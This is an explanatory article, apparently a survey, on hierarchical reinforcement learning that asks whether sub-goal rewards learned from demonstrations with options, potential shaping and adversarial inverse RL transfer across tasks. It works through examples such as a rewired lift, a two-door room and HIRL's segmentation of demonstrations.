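# Hierarchical reward learning with options: can learned sub-goal rewards support generalisation across tasks?

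## What are options, and what is a reward for a sub-goal?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent solves a long task by calling on shorter pieces of behaviour. A standard kind of piece is the option, a small policy that runs for several steps and then hands back control. Hierarchical reward learning gives each option its own reward function and infers these functions from data, usually recordings of an expert doing the task. The aim is to reuse the learned rewards in other tasks. For example, most household jobs for a robot involve picking something up, and a robot with a good learned criterion for "the gripper holds the object" could in principle use it in all those jobs. Whether this works depends on what the agent carries over to the new task and how that task differs from the old one.

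### From single actions to options

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward. It usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities are also called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

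A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

According to the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning and planning algorithms use this equation as an update rule. In each update, called a backup, they set a state's estimated value to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. An optimal policy attains the highest possible value in every state.

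Every decision in an ordinary MDP lasts one time step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, lifted that restriction by introducing options. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- an internal policy, which picks the actions while it runs;
- a termination function β(s), the probability that it stops on reaching state s.

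Their example is opening a door. The internal policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it; the termination function is 1 once the door is open; the initiation set contains only states with a door. The internal policy needs to be defined only for states where the option can run, which the initiation set and termination function determine. For example, a controller that docks a robot with its battery charger can ignore every state in which the charger is out of sight. An ordinary action is also an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can freely mix single-step and longer options.

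Above the options sits a policy over options. It selects an option, the agent follows that option until it terminates, and the policy over options selects again. (Some methods that come up later use one-step options, which the agent chooses afresh at every time step, so that there is no termination function to learn.)

An option that starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′ has this backup:

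Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Suppose that an option takes three steps to leave a room, each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9 and the exit state has a value of 10. The discounted rewards sum to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The exit state is three steps away, so its value is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729. The option's value is therefore −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. If the duration or the exit state is random, the backup averages over the possibilities. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with any fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time, so the existing convergence theory for such processes applies to options.

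The worked case illustrates most of the argument for reusing options. The numbers −2.71 and 0.729 depend on the option, the step costs and the dynamics, while the exit's value of 10 depends on what happens afterwards. If a new task makes the exit worth only 2, the option's value drops to −2.71 + 0.729 × 2 = −1.25. Another option may now be the better choice, but the agent does not have to relearn how to leave the room. If instead the exit is still worth 10 but the floor becomes slippery and reaching it takes six steps, the option is worth about 0.63, and −2.71 and 0.729 are no longer correct.

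The best-known illustration is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room has two options, one for each hallway that leads out of it, and single moves go in the wrong direction a third of the time. With the goal in a hallway, planning with these eight options gave accurate values for every state after two rounds of backups, whereas planning with single moves had only produced values for cells within two steps of the goal. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning problem, because they stop only at hallways. Adding the single moves back fixed this and gave close to the right values for every state by the fourth round. Options can therefore speed up planning a great deal, but they limit what an agent can do if it has no other actions.

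### Rewards for sub-goals

The hallway options in those planning experiments were given in advance. To learn them instead, Sutton and colleagues assigned a sub-goal value g(s) to each state where an option could end. This value was +1 for the target hallway and 0 for the other hallway and all other states outside the room. The option's policy maximises the discounted sum of the rewards collected along the way and g at the state where the option stops. Each option thus becomes a small RL problem with its own Bellman equation, and standard Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action in each state) learned all eight options while the agent moved at random. The researchers took the sub-goals as given and left open where they should come from.

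In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define an option reward in general terms as a function that belongs to one option and assigns a number to each state-action pair. It is also called a pseudo-reward or subgoal reward. Here, a sub-goal reward is a reward function that applies only while the agent is carrying out one option or one segment of a task. For example, the reward for a grasping option might be positive when the gripper holds the object, and the reward for reaching a doorway might be 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else.

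A whole-task reward comes with the problem, runs from the first step to the last, and defines success. A sub-goal reward is internal to the agent and ranks only the ways of doing one part of the task. An agent can collect all of a sub-goal reward and still fail the task, for example by perfectly grasping the wrong cup. Conversely, picking up a key in a video game may add nothing to the game's score, even though the agent can't reach any later level without it.

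Researchers have disagreed about how much of the whole-task reward should go into a sub-goal reward. *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (2018) leaves it out. Each option gets an MDP with the original states, actions and dynamics, but the reward is for getting closer to the sub-goal, with a large bonus for reaching it. The paper says this makes options reusable, since a later task in the same environment may have a different reward. Dietterich's MAXQ method, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, adds a pseudo-reward to the original reward during learning. MAXQ aims for what Dietterich calls recursive optimality, where each sub-task's policy is the best one given the policies of the sub-tasks beneath it. This is a weak, local standard, and the overall policy can be worse than the best hierarchical policy, but it lets a learner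 solve each sub-task without knowing the context in which it will later run.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward for a sub-goal should be the original task reward plus a bonus that depends on the state where the option stops. Their example has two rooms joined by a hallway, with a patch of cells between the start and the hallway where each step gives a reward of −1. An option that learns only to reach the hallway quickly goes straight through the patch. An option trained on the task reward plus the stopping bonus goes around it, as the best overall route does. Compared with planning using only single moves, planning was much faster with the detour option and slower with the shortest-path option.

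That comparison used only one task, so it does not show which kind of option transfers better to another. If the penalised patch is absent from the new task, the option that learned to avoid it takes an unnecessary detour, and the shortest-path option works better. Including the task reward in the sub-goal reward makes the option better suited to the original task but also more dependent on it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

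Writing a sub-goal reward by hand is easy for hallways but quickly gets hard for other tasks. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even inserting a peg needs a non-trivial reward function when the robot works from camera images. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that explains demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary RL starts from a reward and produces behaviour. IRL suits tasks such as driving, which people do easily but would struggle to specify. A more direct approach, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state, but small errors can compound as the learner drifts into states the expert never visited. Copied actions also give the agent little guidance when the world changes, whereas a reward, if it is the right one, gives it something to retrain on.

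Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy, and neither does reward shaping, which adds differences of a state potential (see the next section). But as Gleave and Toyer note, other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Suppose an expert always turns left at a junction. The reward could be a bonus for the left-hand room or a penalty for a hazard in the right-hand room. Both fit the recordings, but they would lead to different behaviour in a new building with the hazard on the left. More data does not generally remove the ambiguity.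 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch start from the fact that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The problem is probably worse for sub-goal rewards than for whole-task rewards, since one segment of a demonstration covers fewer states than the full recording.

A widely used way of choosing among the candidates is the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each path ζ by feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum θ·f(ζ). The learned model has to reproduce the average feature counts of the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths do so, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that adds no preference beyond what the feature counts require. When the dynamics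 are deterministic, the result is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Suboptimal choices are therefore improbable under the model but never impossible, which matters with human demonstrators. The fitting procedure adjusts θ until the model's expected feature counts match those in the data. For random dynamics, Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant, maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Plain entropy also counts the randomness of the environment, and so it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

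The original application is also an early example of using one learned reward for many goals. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Each destination defines a slightly different MDP, but they assumed that drivers' preferences about roads and turns do not depend on where they are going, so one set of weights could serve every trip. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The model was given the destination for each trip and reused only the learned preferences about how to get there.

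Adversarial imitation avoids the separate step of finding a reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) work with a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. They proved that running IRL and then RL on the recovered reward amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. Their algorithm, GAIL, searches for that policy directly. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The two train in alternation. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the objective compactly as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the gap between two distributions) between the two occupancy measures, minus a weighted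 entropy term.

GAIL learns a policy, but the reward it learns alongside may not be useful for training other agents. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as IRL because it does not recover the reward function, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) likewise warns that the learned rewards may not correspond to a true one. GAIL's discriminator compares the expert with the current learner. Once the learner matches the expert exactly, the best possible discriminator cannot distinguish them and gives every state-action pair they visit the same score. A new agent in a new environment would learn nothing from that score. A later method, AIRL, restructures the discriminator so that it can produce a reusable reward under certain conditions, which the next section covers.

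### What an agent can carry over, and what can change

Transfer learning uses knowledge from one or more source tasks to do better on a target task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists samples, options, policies, models and value functions among the things that an agent can carry across. For hierarchical reward learning, three matter most:

- *Policy transfer* runs or fine-tunes an already trained policy in the new environment.
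- *Reward transfer* discards the policy and trains a new one in the new environment on the reward learned elsewhere.
- *Option transfer* keeps the options and learns a new policy over them.

A method that infers a reward for each option ends up with all three, and experiments often transfer several of them to a new task at once. If an agent starts the new task with its old options and then fine-tunes them on its old rewards, we cannot tell from a good score alone whether the options or the rewards helped.

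Studies differ just as much in what they change between tasks. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some papers vary only the reward, such as the goal's location, others vary the layout but keep the dynamics in a loose sense, and others allow only slight changes to the dynamics. Layout and dynamics overlap because moving a wall changes the transition probabilities of the cells beside it, which is formally a change of dynamics. Steps still work the same way wherever there is no wall.

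The grid below adds two more kinds of change, a new body and a new order of sub-tasks. Its entries are predictions based on the definitions, made before looking at any experiment.

| What changes | Carry the policy | Carry the reward | Carry the options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics (slippery floor, simulator to real robot) | Actions have new effects; may need fine-tuning or fail | Usable if the old dynamics have not leaked into it | Internal policies run the same risk as a whole policy |
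| Body (an arm with an extra joint) | Usually cannot run, since inputs and outputs differ | Usable if it depends only on things both bodies share | Internal policies cannot run; the sub-goals may still make sense |
| Goal | Still leads to the old goal | Still favours the old goal, unless the goal is a separate input | Useful if the new goal lies at or near places where options stop |
| Layout (moved walls, new building) | Works where the old situations recur | Usable if its features exist in the new layout | Work where the local situation recurs |
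| Order of sub-tasks | Repeats the old order | A whole-task reward may fix the old order; sub-goal rewards can follow a new one | Need a new policy over options, and initiation sets that cover the new starting points |

Much of the literature belongs in the goal row. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as a reward function on a fixed MDP, so tasks can differ only in their rewards. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, finds that most of the representation-based methods it discusses make the same assumption, and lists transfer across different dynamics as an open question.

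*Predictive representations* (2024) observes that options are defined for one environment and do not naturally transfer to another with a different transition function. It describes a workaround by Han and Tschiatschek, which records the features of the world that each option tends to produce, then uses an IRL algorithm in the new environment to find a policy that produces similar ones. The method resembles reward transfer because the agent keeps a description of what the option achieves and relearns how to achieve it.

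A reward can also apply to robots with different bodies, even when a policy cannot. In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one task pairs a three-link robot arm with a four-link arm. Their states and actions have different numbers of dimensions, so the first arm's policy cannot run on the second. But the reward depends on the position of the end of the arm, so it can be used for both.

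How well options and sub-goal rewards transfer to a new layout depends heavily on how the agent represents its state. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a proposal by Konidaris and Barto to split the state into an agent space, which transfers directly, and a problem space, which defines the new task. An option that uses observations such as "there is a door two steps ahead" can work in any building with doors, but an option or sub-goal reward that uses grid coordinates works for only one floor plan.

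Whether a result counts as transfer also depends on the comparison. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* sets a strict standard, under which transfer has occurred only if training on a larger set of tasks always leaves the agent at least as good on any task as training on a subset of them. Most experiments require only that the agent beat one that learns from scratch. This is a weak test of a learned sub-goal reward, because the old options may help whatever reward the agent then trains on. A better test would keep the options fixed and run the new task with and without the learned reward.

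## When should a reward learned in one task hold in another?

An agent can safely reuse a learned reward if the policy that maximises it in the new environment also maximises the expert's true reward there. Demonstrations never determine the true reward completely, so safe reuse depends on which wrong rewards fit the data and whether their errors change the optimal policy in the new environment. Researchers have worked out much of the theory for whole-task rewards. Options add two problems. Shaping terms can fail to cancel when one option ends and the next begins, and an option's own reward can leave out what happens after it stops.

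### Potential shaping

Reward shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ never changes which policies are optimal. The added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts the same amount after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses that amount, so the value of each action becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and the ranking of actions stays the same. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by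 repeating the loop. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the same shift for the soft Q-function, the version of Q that maximum-entropy methods use.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates it as follows: if a bonus is not a difference of potentials, there is some environment and some reward for which no policy optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

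After k steps, the intermediate shaping terms cancel, leaving γᵏΦ(end) − Φ(start). Shaping can therefore change where the agent prefers to finish unless all end states have a potential of zero. This matters for options because they always end.

The shaping theorem holds for any dynamics, as long as the agent computes the shaping term from the state it reaches. But many learned rewards depend only on the state and action, so they can only include the shaping term as an average over next states under the old dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this dependence on the old dynamics to explain why inferred rewards fail in new environments.

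Suppose a lift has two buttons. The top button leads to a floor where the agent collects a reward of 10, and the bottom one leads to an empty floor. The task ends on either floor. If γ is 0.9, the lift has a value of 9. If the potential of each state equals its value, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for the top button and 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for the bottom one. On the good floor it is 10 − 10 = 0, and on the empty floor it is also 0. An agent trained on this reward correctly presses the top button. Now suppose an electrician swaps the wires. The learned reward is still 0 for the top button and −9 for the bottom one, so an agent trained on it presses the top button and reaches the empty floor. An agent trained on the true reward, 10 for being on the good floor, would press the bottom button.

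### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action under the learner's current policy, so the discriminator only has to learn f. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), or f plus a bonus for randomness. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and f equals the log of the expert's action probabilities. This is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best available. The 0 and −9 in the lift are also advantages, and they show why this version of f transfers badly.

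Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the learned reward, and h is a potential that should absorb the shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. To transfer the reward, the agent keeps g and discards h.

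Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled, for a set of dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They proved that a reward disentangled for all possible dynamics can depend only on the state. For the converse, they require that the true reward and the learned reward g depend only on the state, and that the dynamics in which g was learned are "decomposable". This means that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Any error in g must take the form γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s) for some function φ. Since neither reward depends on the action, this expression must be the same for every action. In a deterministic environment, all the states reachable in one step from s must then have the same φ, and the links extend that equality to every state, so the error is constant.

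The argument does not fully carry over to random dynamics, where only the average of φ has to be the same for each action. If an environment moves at random regardless of the agent's actions, every state-only reward fits the expert equally well, even if all the states are linked. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that detects this case. The test subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action, stacks the differences, and requires the result to have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If actions have no effect, the differences are all zero, so the environment fails the test.

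Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different condition, that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the transition matrix under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They show that large random matrices almost always satisfy it and conclude that AIRL's inner RL algorithm causes its poor transfer in some studies. But the environment that ignores actions also satisfies this condition whenever every state can eventually lead to every other, so the condition is not sufficient. Random matrices also let almost any state lead directly to any other, unlike the transitions in a maze or a robot. The paper's practical advice may be more reliable. They learn the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh data from the current policy, then train the new agent with SAC, which reuses old data, and report much better transfer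 from this pairing.

Fu and colleagues' experiments support the state-only restriction. In random MDPs with 16 states, a state-only g matched the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under new dynamics, while a reward that also depended on actions did only slightly better than random choice. In a maze whose wall had moved to the other side, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. A simulated four-legged robot was trained to run and then had two legs disabled. Retraining it on the AIRL reward gave a score of 130, well above the −59 from transferring GAIL's policy but far below the 316 from retraining on the true reward.

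State-only rewards also have a drawback, because they cannot directly penalise an action, such as using a motor. On an imitation task with a simulated running robot, where nothing changed between training and testing, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

### How many experts, and in which environments?

One way to remove the ambiguity is to make the reward depend only on the state. Another is to observe experts in several environments. In the lift example, if an expert presses the top button before the rewiring and the bottom button afterwards, we can rule out a reward for pressing the top button.

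Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much one expert leaves open. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, and that the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. For any function v over states, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

then explains the policy, and v is the value function that goes with it. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities per cell, or 300 numbers, so 100 remain free, one for each state.

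Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or their environments differ enough. Rolland and colleagues showed that they differ enough if and only if stacking the two experts' matrices I − γT, with one pair of blocks for each action, gives a matrix of rank 2|S| − 1. Here T is the transition matrix for that action. In a 100-cell grid, the condition held for two experts whose moves had different amounts of noise, and for two experts who differed only in their discount factors.

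Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully if the environment has an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes regardless of what the agent does, like the weather or a stock price. For example, a bonus for windy days affects no decision, so it can't be inferred from behaviour. But for the same reason, the learner may not need to know it. Their condition for transfer to a third environment is therefore weaker than full identification. It requires only that an expert there would add no information about the reward beyond what the earlier experts gave. In a grid with wind, four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

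All these results assume perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly a learned reward can transfer when data are finite. Its example has two states, and the true reward is 1 in one of them, the good state. Actions have no effect in the first expert's environment and only a tiny effect in the second's. A reward with the wrong sign, −1 in the good state, fits the first expert exactly and the second almost exactly. The two environments pass the rank test because it depends only on whether they differ, not on how much. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, the wrong reward makes it leave.

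They replace the rank test with an angle. In each environment, the shaping terms that behaviour cannot reveal form a subspace of all possible rewards. If the subspaces of the two experts meet at a wide angle, a reward that nearly fits both must be close to the true one. If ε̂ measures how far the experts are from optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

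ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the second principal angle between the subspaces (the first is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is invisible everywhere). With only one expert, they can guarantee approximate transfer only to environments close to the original. The constants in these bounds are enormous. For the usual entropy bonus, γ = 0.9 and four actions, one factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. The bounds therefore say more about which environments to compare than about how much data to collect. In a windy grid, the learned reward did transfer better as the angle between the two experts' environments grew.

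If different environments reveal different things about the reward, it makes sense to choose where to collect demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a learner that can watch the agent in any environment it chooses, and shows that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers the more realistic case where the list of environments is fixed and demonstrations are hard to collect. Its algorithm first cycles through the list to get a rough reward estimate, then repeatedly collects a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion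 to one over the number of demonstrations, however long the list is. Environments outside the list can have a further error that more demonstrations on the list will not remove, because no environment on the list reveals the relevant part of the reward.

With 100 random mazes to choose from, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple rotation did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block all the goals but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

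Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 unseen environments after training on a varied set of ten. The worst loss was 0.126 with active selection and no first phase, 0.196 with rotation, and 0.244 for a reward learned in a single environment. Behavioural cloning from a single environment had a loss of 0.200, so copying the expert's actions transferred better than inferring a reward from the same kind of data. The rewards could depend on actions, and training in only one environment left the reward ambiguous. So far, the method handles only small, finite environments and rewards that are linear in known features.

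### Can the learned reward train a new agent?

A reward must also work as a training signal for an agent that starts from scratch. Adversarial methods train the reward and policy together, so the policy may score well even when the reward is poor. *EvIL* (2024) reports that new agents trained from scratch on rewards from conventional IRL consistently failed to become optimal, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found similar failures for rewards learned from human-style preferences instead of demonstrations, and call for routine retraining tests.

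*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, gives a more favourable result for AIRL. The researchers froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it with PPO. The agent reached 59.1% of held-out goals, compared with 8.9% for random movement. Canonical AIRL, which keeps the reward and shaping terms separate, did best, at 80.9% for its state-only part. The policy trained alongside a reward can be a misleading guide to how useful that reward is to a new agent. In a variant of AIRL that adds a hidden context variable, the original policy reached only 4.2% of goals, but a new agent trained on the same reward reached 59.2%.

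The frozen discriminator from GAIL also did well, at 61.7%, although in theory its output should become flat once the learner matches the expert. Presumably training stopped before that point, so some signal remained. The test varied the goals but not the physics, so it is a weaker check of disentanglement than the test on the robot with two disabled legs. Reaching the goal did not mean behaving like the expert, since the complete routes generated from the AIRL reward were 12 to 14 times too long.

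### What happens at a switch between options

Methods such as oIRL, which a later section covers, fit a separate reward to each option. The potential may then depend on the option too. Write χ(s, ω) for the potential of state s while option ω is running. Suppose ω starts in s₀ and stops after k steps in s, where ω′ takes over and runs until step m, ending in s″. Within each option the shaping terms cancel as before, and leave

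- for ω: γᵏχ(s, ω) − χ(s₀, ω)
- for ω′: γᵐχ(s″, ω′) − γᵏχ(s, ω′)

The two terms for state s cancel only if both options give it the same potential. Otherwise, each switch leaves

χ(s, ω) − χ(s, ω′)

discounted by γᵏ. The agent can influence this term in two ways, so it can change the optimal behaviour. Option ω earns χ(s, ω) at its exit and is drawn to exits where its own potential is high. The policy over options pays χ(s, ω′) when it selects the next option, so it is biased against options with a high potential in s. If χ approximates each option's value, as h does in AIRL, the agent pays most for selecting the most promising options.

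One fix is to discard the potentials and keep only the reward part, as AIRL does. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) suggests another. It explains that when the potential depends on actions, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to the learned value before it compares actions. The same reasoning works for options if the shaping term at a switch uses the new option's potential for the state where that option takes over. All the terms along the path except the first then cancel, so the policy over options should choose the option with the highest learned value plus χ(s, ω).

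Even with the potentials discarded, AIRL determines a reward only up to a constant. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every step does not change which policy is best. But an option ends, so an extra reward of 1 per step would favour slow exits over quick ones. Options with separately learned rewards can also have different constants, and a policy over options that compares their totals would favour the option with the largest constant.

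### The two-door example

An option reward can be misleading even if it contains no shaping and no stray constant. Suppose an option is meant to take the agent out of a room with two doors, and there is no discounting. The total reward for leaving is −2 by door A and −4 by door B. The old and new tasks differ only in the reward for the rest of the journey.

| | Leaving the room | Rest, old task | Total, old task | Rest, new task | Total, new task |
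| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Door B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

In the old task, the option learns to leave the room by door A. If it still does so in the new task, the journey costs 11 instead of 5. Retraining the option on the cost of leaving does not help, because door A is still the cheaper way out. The reward is correct for leaving the room, but it omits the rest of the journey. Leaving by door A costs 2 less than leaving by door B, so A is the right choice as long as the rest of the journey costs at most 2 more from A than from B. It cost 3 less from A in the old task but costs 8 more in the new one, so using door A there gives a loss of 8 − 2 = 6.

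Shaping can make this worse. Suppose the option's potential at each door reflects the old cost of the rest of the task, −3 at A and −6 at B. The shaped costs of leaving are then 5 through A and 10 through B, so A's advantage grows from 2 to 5. If door A jams and leaving through it costs 6, B has the lower unshaped cost, 4 compared with 6. A still has the lower shaped cost, 9 compared with 10, so the option would choose A and the agent would incur a total cost of 6 + 9 = 15 in the new task.

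The bias in selecting the next option appears when each door has its own option. Suppose the options' potentials at the start are the old totals, −5 for the option that uses A and −10 for the one that uses B. The shaped reward is then −2 − 3 + 5 = 0 for using A and −4 − 6 + 10 = 0 for using B, so the comparison no longer reflects the rewards for leaving, −2 through A and −4 through B. In another task, where the reward for the rest is −4 from A and −3 from B, the true totals are −6 and −7, so A is better. A policy over options that adds the true reward for the rest to these shaped rewards compares −4 with −3 and picks B.

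Dietterich's work on MAXQ distinguishes recursive from hierarchical optimality, and the two differ in the new task. Always using door A is recursively optimal because it is the best solution to the sub-task of leaving the room efficiently. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best policy that the hierarchy allows, and in the new task it uses door B. Door A meets both standards in the old task, so a good score there does not reveal the loss of 6 that results from learning the option without its context.

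If each door has its own option and the policy over options compares the true totals for the whole journey, it correctly picks B, because 4 + 1 is less than 2 + 9. However, the number of options grows with the number of exits, and someone or something has to identify the exits first.

Alternatively, the agent can keep a single option and give it the stopping bonus from Sutton and colleagues' reward-respecting subtasks. If the bonus is −9 at door A and −1 at door B, the option learns to use B and the total is 5. If the bonus still has its old values of −3 at A and −6 at B, the option uses A and loses 6 again. The agent therefore has to re-estimate the bonus in each new task.

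Inferring the option's reward from demonstrations has the same difficulty. An expert who always leaves by door A in the old task may do so because A is the quicker exit, because the rest of the journey is easier from there, or because reaching A is the sub-goal. Cao and colleagues proved that one expert can be enough to identify a reward over a fixed, finite number of steps, if the reward does not change over time and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. But the learner must also know the reward for the final state. For an option, this final reward is the value of the exit for the rest of the task, which is usually unknown. Demonstrations from the new task would help, since an expert who leaves by door B when the rest of the journey is easier from there cannot be treating door A as the sub-goal.

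## How are sub-goals and their rewards found in demonstrations?

A recording of an expert contains states and actions, but nothing that marks where one sub-goal ends and the next begins. One way to infer sub-goal rewards is to cut the recording into segments first and then fit a reward to each. Some methods cut where the motion changes, and others cut where a different reward starts to explain the actions better. (Methods that infer option labels jointly with the policy, and demonstrators who plan with hidden options, come up later.)

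### HIRL: cutting where the motion changes

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) consider robot tasks whose true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the robot gets no guidance until it first succeeds. They assume that each task has a fixed but unknown sequence of sub-goals, and that the robot succeeds when it has reached them all in order. Their method, hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning (HIRL), infers the sequence from a few demonstrations.

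HIRL first looks for transitions. It treats the motion within a segment as linear, so that the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + wₜ

A transition is a moment when A changes. Estimating every matrix would take a lot of data, so HIRL detects only the changes. It slides a short window along each demonstration and fits a Gaussian mixture to all the windows, which groups them into clusters, each with a mean and a spread. If two successive states are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of the second is a linear function of the first, so each cluster corresponds to one linear regime. HIRL marks a transition whenever the most likely cluster changes.

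Many of these transitions are accidental, such as a moment's hesitation. HIRL therefore pools the transition states from all the demonstrations and clusters them again by where and when they occur. Each cluster becomes a sub-goal, represented as an ellipsoid in the state space, and HIRL orders the sub-goals by when their clusters occur. In a simulated parallel-parking task, HIRL found two intermediate sub-goals from five demonstrations, one for positioning the car and one for turning it to the correct angle before reversing.

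The agent also needs a record of which sub-goals it has reached. Krishnan and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent must visit cell 0 before cell 1 gives any reward, and a narrow passage separates the two. The correct direction in the passage depends on whether the agent has already been to cell 0, so no policy based on position alone can solve the task. HIRL adds a progress vector v to the state, with one entry per sub-goal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 when the agent enters that sub-goal's region, if the previous entry is already 1. This adds far less to the state than the agent's whole history would.

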